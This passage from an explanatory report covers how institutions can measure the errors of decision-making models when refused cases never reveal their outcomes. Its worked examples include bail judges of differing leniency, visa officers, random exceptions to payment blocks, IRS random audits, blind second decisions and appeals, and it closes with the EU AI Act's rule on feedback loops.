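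Reasoning also made the models more accurate. The share of questions that they got wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average. But repeated sampling was less likely to reveal the remaining mistakes. Althoubi tried seven ways of giving more weight to confident answers, with eight models on five tests, and none was reliably better than a simple majority vote.

### Strict and lenient judges

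The methods above need several answers about the same case, but most institutions have only one official decide each case. An institution can still learn from differences between its officials if it assigns cases to them more or less at random.

American bail hearings are the best-studied example. A judge decides whether a defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, partly by predicting whether the defendant will return to court. Nobody finds out what a jailed defendant would have done, which is the selective labels problem again. But if courts assign cases to judges at random, lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, so the lenient judges' records show how some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed behave when released.

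*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and others, introduced contraction, a way to test a model using differences in leniency between decision-makers. Suppose lenient and strict judges each hear 1,000 similar cases. The lenient judges release 900 people, of whom 135 miss a court date. The strict judges release 800, of whom 104 do. A researcher takes the 900 people whom the lenient judges released and removes the 100 whom the model rates riskiest. If 45 of those 100 missed a court date, 90 of the remaining 800 did. Also jailing those 100 would have matched the strict judges' release rate, with 14 fewer missed court dates.

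The researcher doesn't have to guess any outcomes, because the model only chooses whom to jail from among the people the lenient judges released. Contraction therefore can't test a model that would release someone those judges had jailed, or evaluate release rates above theirs (90% in this example).

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, made this kind of comparison with data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges there had to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date. They released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The researchers compared judges who worked in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week. Within these groups, the judges' leniency seemed unrelated to the recorded characteristics of their defendants.

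The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The table shows by how much stricter judges reduced missed court dates relative to this group, and what would have happened if the extra people jailed had been those a model rated riskiest.

| Stricter judges | Extra defendants jailed | Reduction achieved by judges | Reduction if the model chose | Extra jailing the model needed to match the judges |
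|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 points |
| Average of the four stricter fifths | 13.0 points | 18.7% | 32.9% | 6.3 points |

The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed more defendants than the most lenient fifth did. They could have chosen all of these additional defendants from the 12% with the highest predicted risk, but only about a third came from that group.

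The comparison assumes that released defendants with the same predicted risk are equally risky on average, whether a lenient or a strict judge released them. If lenient judges are better at recognizing reliable people from their behavior in court, their skill makes the model look better than it is. Kleinberg and colleagues report evidence against this possibility.

The researchers' best-known estimates are that using a model could reduce missed court dates by about 25% without jailing more people, or reduce the number of people jailed by about 42% without increasing missed dates. These estimates require a stronger assumption. Either policy would release some defendants whom judges had jailed, and the researchers had to assume that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records. They found broadly similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what the records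 left out.

Leniency comparisons also can't correct a faulty label. A missed court date is a fairly direct record of what New York law required judges to predict. Where judges must also predict new crimes, researchers use re-arrest as the label, but re-arrest depends partly on whom the police watch.

### Finding a range for the missing answers

Random assignment can also show how many refused applicants might have been acceptable. Suppose a visa service assigns similar applications at random to three officers. The figures in the table are per 100 applications, and each officer handles enough cases that chance differences are negligible. *T* is the unknown number of applicants per 100 who would overstay if they received a visa.

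| Officer | Visas granted | Overstays | Possible values of *T* | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 9 | 9–19 | 28 − *T* |
| B | 60 | 3 | 3–43 | 46 − *T* |
| C | 85 | 2 | 2–17 | 19 − *T* |

Officer A saw nine overstays and refused ten people, so *T* is between 9, if none of those ten would have overstayed, and 19, if all of them would have. Because the three officers see similar applicants, *T* must be the same for all of them and lie in all three ranges, which puts it between 9 and 17.

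Economists call this partial identification, which means finding every answer consistent with the data when the data don't determine a single one. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* proves that, without further assumptions, no method can narrow this kind of range. The width of each officer's range is the number of people that officer refused, so lenient officers are especially informative. Officer B adds nothing here, but officer C lowers the upper limit because C refused different people than officer A did. If the ranges had not overlapped, at least one assumption would be false. The officers might, for example, have received different kinds of applicants.

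Estimating a single rate rather than a range requires a stronger assumption. Officer A granted 30 more visas than officer B and saw six more overstays, so the overstay rate for the extra visas was 20%. Some methods assume that this rate applies to all applicants with the same recorded facts. That is valid if, for example, the files contain everything that helps predict an overstay. The assumption fails here because 20% is outside the possible range. The extra visas probably went to doubtful applicants, who were riskier than average.

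The same paper proposes a way to train models to perform well even under the worst case the range allows. In a test with 10,459 loan records and ten simulated loan officers, this method generally produced more accurate models than training on approved applicants alone. The advantage grew as unrecorded information influenced approvals more. The method also outperformed one that assumed a single answer, even when that assumption was true, possibly because the single answer was harder to estimate.

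The last column of the table gives a more definite result. An officer's wrong decisions are the overstays plus the refusals of people who would have gone home. Out of 100 applicants, 100 − *T* would go home. Officer A gave visas to 81 of them and so refused 19 − *T*. Adding the nine overstays gives 28 − *T* wrong decisions. The same calculation gives 46 − *T* for officer B and 19 − *T* for officer C. Whatever the value of *T*, officer C made nine fewer wrong decisions than officer A, and officer A made 18 fewer than officer B, although nobody knows any officer's total.

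The same arithmetic applies to the staggered deployment described earlier, in which a model caused six extra refusals per 100 applications. If overstays fell from five to four per 100 applications, the extra refusals prevented one overstay, so on balance five of the six were wrong.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary, discusses a statistical method by Ben-Michael and others for comparing decision-making systems. The method can estimate the difference between two systems that an institution has used, but it can give only a range for a system that nobody has used.

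Even then, the comparison can be decisive. Suppose an office granted 60 of 100 visas and is considering two rules, both of which would refuse the other 40 people. Among the 60 people with known outcomes, the first rule is wrong 12 times and the second 6 times. Including the other 40, the first rule makes between 12 and 52 mistakes and the second between 6 and 46. These ranges overlap, but the second rule always makes 6 fewer mistakes, because both rules refuse the same 40 people and so make the same number of mistakes among them.

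The test by Liu and colleagues described earlier uses the same principle. It compares both rules under each possible set of missing outcomes, so it doesn't need officials who differ in strictness. The researchers point out that the test could matter under American employment law, which may forbid an employer's selection procedure if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

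### Treating expert agreement as the right answer

Leniency comparisons require disagreement between officials, unlike the method described earlier, which relies on agreement because it treats near-unanimous refusals as correct. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) developed that earlier method further in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* and tested how it fails when experts share a prejudice.

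The method first trains a model to predict the officials' decisions. If the model gives a decision at least 95% probability, and its probabilities match the actual frequencies, officials nearly always decide such cases the same way. But one official may have handled most of them, and the apparent consensus may be that person's habit. The method therefore calculates how much the prediction would change if each official's past cases had slightly more weight. It accepts the consensus only if the prediction doesn't depend heavily on a few people. The final model trains on the officials' decisions in cases where the consensus was accepted and on observed outcomes in the rest.

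The researchers applied this to 46,544 calls to the child protection hotline in Allegheny County between 2010 and 2014, before the county introduced its screening tool. A model trained only to predict removals from home ranked too low the cases in which investigators confirmed the allegation and those in which the county offered the family services. Hotline workers had recognized many of these cases as serious. The combined model was better at finding them and remained about as good at predicting removals. Among the quarter of calls it rated riskiest, 50.0% involved a Black child, compared with 48.8% for the model trained on removals.

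These results suggest that the hotline workers knew something that was missing from removal records, but don't prove that the workers were right. County staff confirmed the allegations and offered the services, so they may have shared some of the hotline workers' assumptions. And the researchers could check these outcomes only in cases that the workers had chosen to investigate.

To create a test with known answers, the researchers simulated 20 experts who decided which emergency patients needed priority care. The patients' vital signs came from real hospital records, but the researchers defined who needed priority. In some simulations, the experts wrongly turned away women. The table gives each model's AUC, the ranking measure used earlier for credit models.

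| Experts' bias | Outcomes only | Expert decisions only | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the experts turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.669 | 0.816 |
| Every expert turns away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.612 | 0.807 |
| Every expert turns away every woman | 0.795 | 0.544 | 0.602 |

In the first two rows, the experts' decisions about women varied enough that the method mostly ignored them. In the third, the prejudice was universal, so the method treated it as expert knowledge. Prejudice does little harm to the combined model when it affects 80% of decisions, but severe harm when it affects all of them.

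De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest checking how much the method changes the gap between two groups' selection rates. In the simulations, the gap changed by 59 percentage points when the prejudice was universal and by 10–21 points when it was not. A large change is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove bias, because the experts may be correcting a fault in the recorded outcomes.

### When one model makes every decision

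Methods that use differences between decision-makers work only if the feedback loop has left some of those differences in place. Estimating accuracy from agreement requires raters who make different mistakes. Leniency comparisons require officials who would decide some of the same cases differently. The consensus method requires officials who could have disagreed, since otherwise their agreement is not evidence of knowledge.

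Using a single model everywhere removes this variation. Suppose the visa service replaces its three officers with one model that grants 75 of every 100 visas, and six of those 75 visitors overstay. In every office, the possible overstay rate among all applicants is then 6–31%. Adding 50 more offices would not narrow that range, because they would all refuse the same kinds of people. Without a lenient officer who admitted some of those people, the service could not learn from its records how many would overstay.

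The consensus method could then do harm. Every decision would pass both of its checks, because each would be perfectly predictable and none would depend on which official made it. The next model would train entirely on the current model's outputs instead of learning from experts.

Buying models from different companies may not restore enough variation. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a randomly chosen language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the expected share would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the applicants who got no interviews may have been unsuitable for the job, but no firm would have hired them and learned whether they were.

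Decisions made before the model was introduced still show how officials differed, if the institution kept the files and recorded who decided each case. They become less useful as the rules and the applicants change.

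## Obtaining evidence the system did not produce

When one model decides every case, an institution has two ways to learn about the people it turns down. It can deliberately treat some of them differently, or it can have someone decide their cases again without seeing the model's answer. Both cost money, and some versions put people at risk.

### Random exceptions

The most direct method is to overrule the model in a small random share of cases and see what happens. For example, a company whose model blocks card payments as suspected fraud seldom finds out whether a blocked payment was legitimate, because the payment never goes through. The company could release some of these payments at random and see which ones the cardholders dispute. It might release more of the borderline payments, where mistakes are more likely, and fewer of those that look almost certainly fraudulent.

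| Model's rating | Payments blocked | Chance of release | Released | Legitimate | Payments that each one represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| Almost certainly fraud | 9,000 | 1% | 90 | 9 | 100 |

Of the 190 released payments, 69 (36%) were legitimate. That is far too high an estimate for all 10,000, because the company deliberately released a larger share of the borderline ones. To correct for this, the company weights each released payment by the inverse of its chance of release, as lenders do with rarely approved applicants. The 60 legitimate borderline payments count ten times each and the other nine count 100 times each, which gives 600 + 900 = 1,500 wrongly blocked payments, or 15% of the total.

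In general, if *y* is 1 for a legitimate payment and 0 for a fraudulent one, and *p* is the payment's chance of release,

estimated number wrongly blocked = the sum of *y*/*p* over the released payments.

This works because a payment with a 1% chance of release counts 100 times if the company releases it and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once.

The estimate is still rough, with a 95% margin of error of about six percentage points either way. The second group could easily have contained 6 or 12 legitimate payments by chance instead of 9, and each one changes the estimated total by 100. The company also has to set the release probabilities in advance and stick to them. If employees stop released payments that look suspicious, the actual probabilities are no longer 10% and 1%, and the weights are wrong.

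The company can also use these weights to predict the effect of a new rule before adopting it. For example, if it stopped blocking borderline payments, it would let through about 600 legitimate payments and 400 fraudulent ones.

### How many cases to check

The number of checks depends on the question. Suppose a visa office thinks that about 10% of its refusals are wrong and wants to estimate the rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. It needs

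1.96² × 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.02² ≈ 865 randomly chosen refusals.

Finding out whether a rarer kind of error exists takes fewer checks. If an error occurs in 1% of cases, the chance of missing it in *n* checks is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 300 checks. An office that checks 300 cases and finds no such errors can therefore be fairly confident that their rate is below 1%.

The number of files that need checking hardly depends on how many cases the office decides in total, so a fixed percentage is a poor target. A 2% sample of 100,000 decisions is 2,000 files, which is plenty, but a 2% sample of 1,000 decisions is only 20. Even if 10% of all the decisions were wrong, a sample of 20 would have a 12% chance of containing no errors.

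An overall error rate can also hide a higher rate in one group. To measure the error rate for a nationality that makes up 5% of refusals with the same precision, the office would need a simple random sample of about 17,300 files. Drawing 865 files directly from that nationality's refusals would take much less work. The office would then weight them by the nationality's share of all refusals when calculating the overall rate.

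All these figures assume the check is always right, which is realistic for a disputed card payment but not for a second opinion.

### Why a cutoff can lock in a mistake

An institution that never makes exceptions to a fixed cutoff can make worse decisions as a result. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) simulated a new bank using data on FICO scores, a common type of credit score in the United States. The bank needed at least 70% of its loans repaid to make a profit. It first lent only to applicants with scores above a cautious cutoff, fitted a model to their repayments, and then lent to anyone whose predicted chance of repaying was above 70%.

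When the starting cutoff was 650 or higher, on a scale from 300 to 820, the resulting rule was essentially useless, no matter how much data the bank collected. Almost everyone with a very high score repays, so those borrowers' records contain little information about how quickly repayment falls at lower scores. More lenient starting cutoffs led to nearly the best possible decisions.

A lenient start does not always solve the problem, because any cutoff leaves some people untested. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that some learning methods can never recover from a cutoff that is too strict. These methods change their rule only when it makes a mistake on the data they have. If a bank lends only to people with scores above 700 and they all repay, the data contain no mistakes, so retraining doesn't change the rule. The bank never discovers that 85% of people with scores between 650 and 700 would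 also have repaid.

One remedy is an *exploring policy*, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval. A bank can still approve everyone it expects to repay and make random exceptions only below the cutoff, perhaps with a 20% chance of approval just below it and a 1% chance far below. It could also replace the random exceptions with a fixed schedule, such as approving every hundredth applicant it would otherwise refuse, although people might learn to exploit a schedule they could predict.

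Kilbertus and colleagues prove that data from an exploring policy, which gives every applicant some chance of approval, are enough in principle to find the best rule. The estimates are less reliable when some of those chances are very small.

The bank also has to decide when to stop exploring. Suppose it earns $200 on a loan that is repaid and loses $800 on one that isn't. For a new kind of applicant, it thinks there is a 70% chance that all of them would repay and a 30% chance that none would. The first loan has an expected loss of $100 (0.7 × $200 − 0.3 × $800), so a bank that judged each loan separately would refuse it. But making that loan would show the bank whether the other applicants of this kind would repay. If ten more apply, the bank has a 70% chance of earning another $2,000 from them, which is worth $1,400 on average.

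Real borrowers with identical files may differ in whether they repay, so one loan reveals little about the group. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) derives the best policy for a lender with many such applicants and an unknown repayment rate. If the lender values profit now more than profit later, it should approve everyone at first, even if the estimated repayment rate is somewhat below the break-even point, and raise the minimum acceptable estimate as evidence accumulates. If the estimate falls below that minimum, the lender should stop lending to these applicants permanently. It should not use a lottery at any stage.

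This policy is best for the lender, but the lender knowingly accepts some entrenched error. As with the 50 test loans described earlier, a run of bad luck can end lending to a profitable group for good. Wei proves that a lender that instead cares only about its average profit over an unlimited future should never let the chance of approval fall to zero, because a temporary loss doesn't affect that average. The proofs assume that the repayment rate never changes. If it can change, the lender has more reason to keep testing.

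Wei also points out that the first policy can be unfair, because it gives early applicants the benefit of the doubt but may not give it to identical people who apply later.

### Random tax audits

Governments also make random checks. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax agency, usually audits returns that look suspicious, so its ordinary audits can't show how much tax everyone else fails to report. Since 2001, its National Research Program has audited returns selected at random. According to Accounting Today, a trade publication, the first round covered about 46,000 returns and deliberately included additional returns from high-income taxpayers so that researchers could draw conclusions about that group. A sample like this needs the same weighting as the released card payments.

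The program's results show that random selection solves only part of the problem. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by the US Congress's auditors, explains that the IRS adjusts its figures for underreporting that examiners fail to detect. For tax years 2014–2016, this adjustment raised the estimate of tax lost to individuals' underreporting from $145 billion to $278 billion a year, so almost half of the final figure is tax that no examiner found. The IRS had not analyzed why examiners missed so much, though it later told GAO that it was developing a new way to estimate the missing amount.

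The IRS is also testing AI models that help choose which returns to include in the program. This could make the audits more productive but could also bring back the bias that random selection was meant to avoid. The estimates remain sound only if returns with low predicted risk keep a known and reasonable chance of selection. In May 2025, work on a process for validating the models was on hold because of other priorities. By August, the IRS had documented how it sets the risk levels used in the sampling.

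The evidence is also getting old. Johnson reports in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the IRS's projections for 2022 still relied partly on audits of 2014–2016 returns. An update due in the fall of 2025 was late, and the head of the IRS had questioned how useful the estimates are.

Ordinary audits are becoming rarer too. CFO Brew, a finance news site, reports that new audits of individual returns fell by 30% from fiscal year 2024 to 2025. By January 2026 the IRS had lost about 36% of its examination and collection staff. In GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), IRS officials warn that fewer audits may leave too little data to train new models or retrain existing ones, for example when a new tax law changes how people behave.

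### Who bears the cost

Random approval is easiest to defend when the institution itself takes the loss. At the online lender Monedo, random approvals produced about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. If Monedo lost the full average loan of $375 on each, the experiment cost it about $200,000.

But some of the burden falls on people outside the institution. A borrower who defaults may find it harder to get credit later. The lender could promise not to report defaults on its test loans, although borrowers who knew this might repay less often. A payment company should compensate anyone who loses money because the company knowingly released a suspicious payment. In a random tax audit, the government pays for the examiner's time, but an honest taxpayer may spend days finding receipts.

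The case for random approval is much weaker when a mistake could seriously harm someone who never agreed to the risk. Kilbertus and colleagues give the example of releasing defendants by coin toss, which they consider unacceptable. It would be worse to leave children in homes that investigators believe are dangerous just to test the investigators' judgment. Comparing lenient and strict judges avoids this problem because it uses differences that already exist.

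An institution can often inspect a random sample of cases without making its decisions at random. A child protection agency could investigate a random 2% of the hotline reports it would normally set aside, and act only on what investigators found. This would intrude on some families who had done nothing wrong, but it would not leave any child in greater danger. A content platform can have people review a random sample of removed posts without restoring them first.

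Visas are a harder case because an inspection can establish whether an applicant's job is real, but an office can learn whether the applicant would leave on time only by admitting them. The office could grant visas to a random 2% of the people it would otherwise refuse, after excluding anyone it considered dangerous. The results would apply only to the kinds of people eligible for selection. Critics could fairly object that a lottery would give different answers to two people with identical files. Supporters could reply that this already happens when two officers differ in strictness, and that the lottery would at least produce evidence.

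A bank or visa office need only make such exceptions in the applicant's favor, because it learns nothing from refusing people at random about how they would have behaved if accepted.

### Deciding again without seeing the first answer

A blind second decision is usually cheaper and safer than a random approval, and it doesn't require observing an outcome. The institution picks finished files at random, removes the decision, the model's score and any notes that hint at either, and gives the files to a second official to decide. The sample should include both approvals and refusals. Otherwise the second official can guess what the first one decided.

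Suppose a visa office does this with 865 files and the two officials disagree on 173 of them, or 20%. Each disagreement contains exactly one wrong decision, so at least 173 of the 1,730 decisions are wrong. The average error rate of the two sets of decisions is therefore at least 10%, or half the rate of disagreement. This minimum holds even if the officials' mistakes aren't independent, because any errors they share would add to the total.

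The minimum error rate is useful only if the second official decides without seeing the first decision. If the second official could see it and deferred to it in half the cases where they would otherwise have disagreed, the disagreement rate would fall from 20% to 10% and the minimum error rate from 10% to 5%, even though no decision had improved.

The office can also measure how much the model influences its staff by showing the score to a random half of the second officials and hiding it from the rest. If those who can't see the score would grant visas to 20% of refused applicants, and those who can see it would grant them to 8%, the score has lowered the grant rate by 12 percentage points. As with a staggered deployment, the comparison would not show which group was right.

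At half an hour per file, 865 second decisions would take one person about 12 weeks. The results must also be recorded. According to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of Administrative Reviews* (2026), staff at a small unit of Britain's Border Force checked the unit's decisions a second time, but nobody was recording the outcomes when the inspection began. The checks may have corrected individual cases, but they left no evidence of how often the unit was wrong. The unit introduced a formal system in June 2025.

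An independent panel can examine the disputed files and a random sample of those on which both officials agreed. If three panel members are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right about 94% of the time, but voting can't remove mistakes they share. Panel members should therefore write down their answers before they discuss a case, and at least some should come from outside the institution.

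A panel is even more useful if it can collect new facts. It can discover that an official overlooked a bank statement by rereading the file, but it has to call the applicant's employer to learn that the employer would have confirmed a job.

### What appeals can and cannot show

Appeals cost the institution less because the people affected do much of the work of finding mistakes. They can also supply facts it never had. But the share of appeals that succeed, called the overturn rate, is a poor measure of how many original decisions were wrong.

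Suppose an office refuses 1,000 applicants and 100 of the refusals are wrong. The table shows three years with this same 10% error rate. Each year, reviewers also mistakenly overturn 5% of the correct refusals that reach them.

| | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Rightly refused people who appeal | Wrong refusals that reviewers detect | Appeals that succeed | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
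| Year 1 | 40 | 60 | 50% | 23 of 100 | 23% |
| Year 2: longer waits discourage appeals | 10 | 40 | 50% | 7 of 50 | 14% |
| Year 3: short waits, careless reviewers | 40 | 60 | 10% | 7 of 100 | 7% |

A manager who watched only the last column would conclude that decisions had improved greatly. The rate can also mislead in the other direction, as it could have in the appeals over the Colombian police cartoon.

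The British inspectors found both problems in practice. Since 2015, many people who are refused permission to enter or stay in Britain have been unable to appeal to a tribunal and can only ask for an administrative review inside the Home Office. Officials suggested to the inspectors that overturn rates indicate the quality of the original decisions. David Bolt, who led the inspection, replied that this is true only if the quality of the reviews is assured and dissatisfied applicants see them as an efficient and effective remedy.

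Many applicants have reason not to request a review. It usually costs £80, refundable if it succeeds, and applicants have between 7 and 28 days to request one. The Home Office originally promised an answer within 28 days, but the reviews of overseas applications that it decided in June 2025 had taken 207 days on average. A student refused a visa in July would probably miss the start of the course even if the review succeeded. If an applicant makes a new visa application instead of waiting, the Home Office treats the review as withdrawn, so a mistake in the original refusal is never counted in the overturn rate.

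The reviewers' independence was also limited. Their training materials were based on those for the original decision-makers, which promotes consistency but could pass on the same misunderstandings. When reviewers found that an overseas refusal needed reconsideration, they returned it to the office that had made it, and sometimes to the same person. They could usually consider only the evidence available for the original decision. An earlier inspection, in 2019, had therefore found that reviews had little or no value when a refusal depended on whether an official believed the applicant.

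Managers were supposed to check a random 2% of experienced reviewers' decisions. They did this in only 14 of the 40 months up to July 2025, and averaged about 1% in the first seven months of 2025. The Home Office said these figures were somewhat too low because they left out decisions about applicants' dependants. Between March 2024 and June 2025, about 79% of the randomly sampled decisions met the required standard, against a target of 90%.

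The inspectors themselves were more positive. They read 114 decisions and had concerns about the reasoning in only one, though many letters contained spelling and grammar mistakes. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the managers applied a more detailed standard, but they show how much a measured error rate depends on who checks the decisions.

The Home Office's guidance lists overturn rates among the factors managers should consider when deciding how many decisions to check. If delays discourage people with good cases from asking for a review, the overturn rate may fall, and managers may then check fewer decisions.

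Appeals are better for finding particular errors than for estimating how common errors are. Several successful appeals about the same rule, document or image are a good reason to examine similar cases, including those nobody appealed.

### When there is no fact to discover

Whether a visitor would have left on time is a fact, even if nobody ever learns it. Some decisions, such as how good an essay is, have no such fact to check them against. Two good teachers can read the essay with equal care and disagree, and no later event will show which of them was right.

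In those cases, an institution can still examine the reasons for each decision. Suppose two teachers mark an essay separately and give it 55 and 70. Both admire the argument, but one has taken off 15 marks because the student wrote in dialect. The school can't discover the essay's true mark, but it can decide whether its marking rules allow that deduction. If they don't, the lower mark is a mistake. If instead the teachers differ because one values originality and the other clarity, and the rules mention both, both marks may be defensible.

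The school should record both marks and the reasons for them, instead of a single label of 62.5. It can then test whether a model's mark falls within the range careful teachers would defend, and whether the mark changes when someone alters a fact that should not matter, as Collier did at St George's.

When teachers discuss their disagreements, a senior or confident teacher may win the argument without being right, so it helps to record each opinion before and after discussion. People also don't argue about assumptions they share. If every teacher at the school considers dialect a fault, they will give the same reasons, and only someone from outside is likely to question deducting marks for it.

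An institution can also abuse the idea that there is no right answer. A bank might say that creditworthiness is a matter of judgment, even though there is a right answer to whether a borrower would have repaid a particular loan.

### Keeping the origin of each label

Independent evidence is of little use if nobody can tell it apart from the thousands of labels that the model produced. An institution needs to record how each label arose. The record should show whether a person or a model made the decision, which version of the model was in use, whether the official had seen its score, and whether anyone later observed an outcome. For a random exception, it should also include the probability that the case was selected, because nobody can calculate the case's weight without it.

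Suppose a visa office has a model that decides clear cases alone and leaves the rest to officials. Of 10,000 applications, 7,000 are clear enough for the model to decide, but the office sends a random 5% of those to officials who can't see the model's answer.

| How the label arose | Files | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| The model decided alone | 6,650 | Neither training nor testing |
| An official decided after seeing the score | 2,900 | Training, with caution |
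| An official decided blind | 350 | Training and testing |
| A random exception led to an observed outcome | 100 | Training and testing |

Excluding the model's own labels keeps the next model from copying them, but it also removes nearly all the clear cases. A model trained only on what remained would learn from an unusual set of applicants, much as a lender learns only from those it approves. The 350 blind decisions supply the missing clear cases. Each covers one of 20 similar files, so it can count 20 times in training.

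A record of a label's origin doesn't make the label correct. Officials who judge cases blind can still share a prejudice, and in the experiment with AI agents' notes described earlier, labeling a note's origin helped only when origin was related to truth. The record can also be wrong. The summaries that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk pasted in from a language model would have been recorded as human writing. An institution usually can't reconstruct the origin of its labels later, so it has to start recording it before the model has influenced most of its files.

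### The European Union's rule on feedback loops

Under Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on the market or into service must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the systems' later inputs. They must also take appropriate measures against any such feedback loops. The article doesn't prescribe a particular method, such as random exceptions or blind decisions.

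The Act's list of high-risk uses covers many of the decisions in this report. It includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* adds migration, asylum and border control. The list omits ordinary content moderation and exempts systems that detect financial fraud, such as the payment company's model.

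Many institutions use a fixed model for a year, then replace it with one trained on that year's records. This creates the same loop, but the rule may not cover it, because a developer could argue that neither model "continues to learn" while in use.

None of this applies yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. The law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, according to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, according to VdA, a Portuguese law firm.
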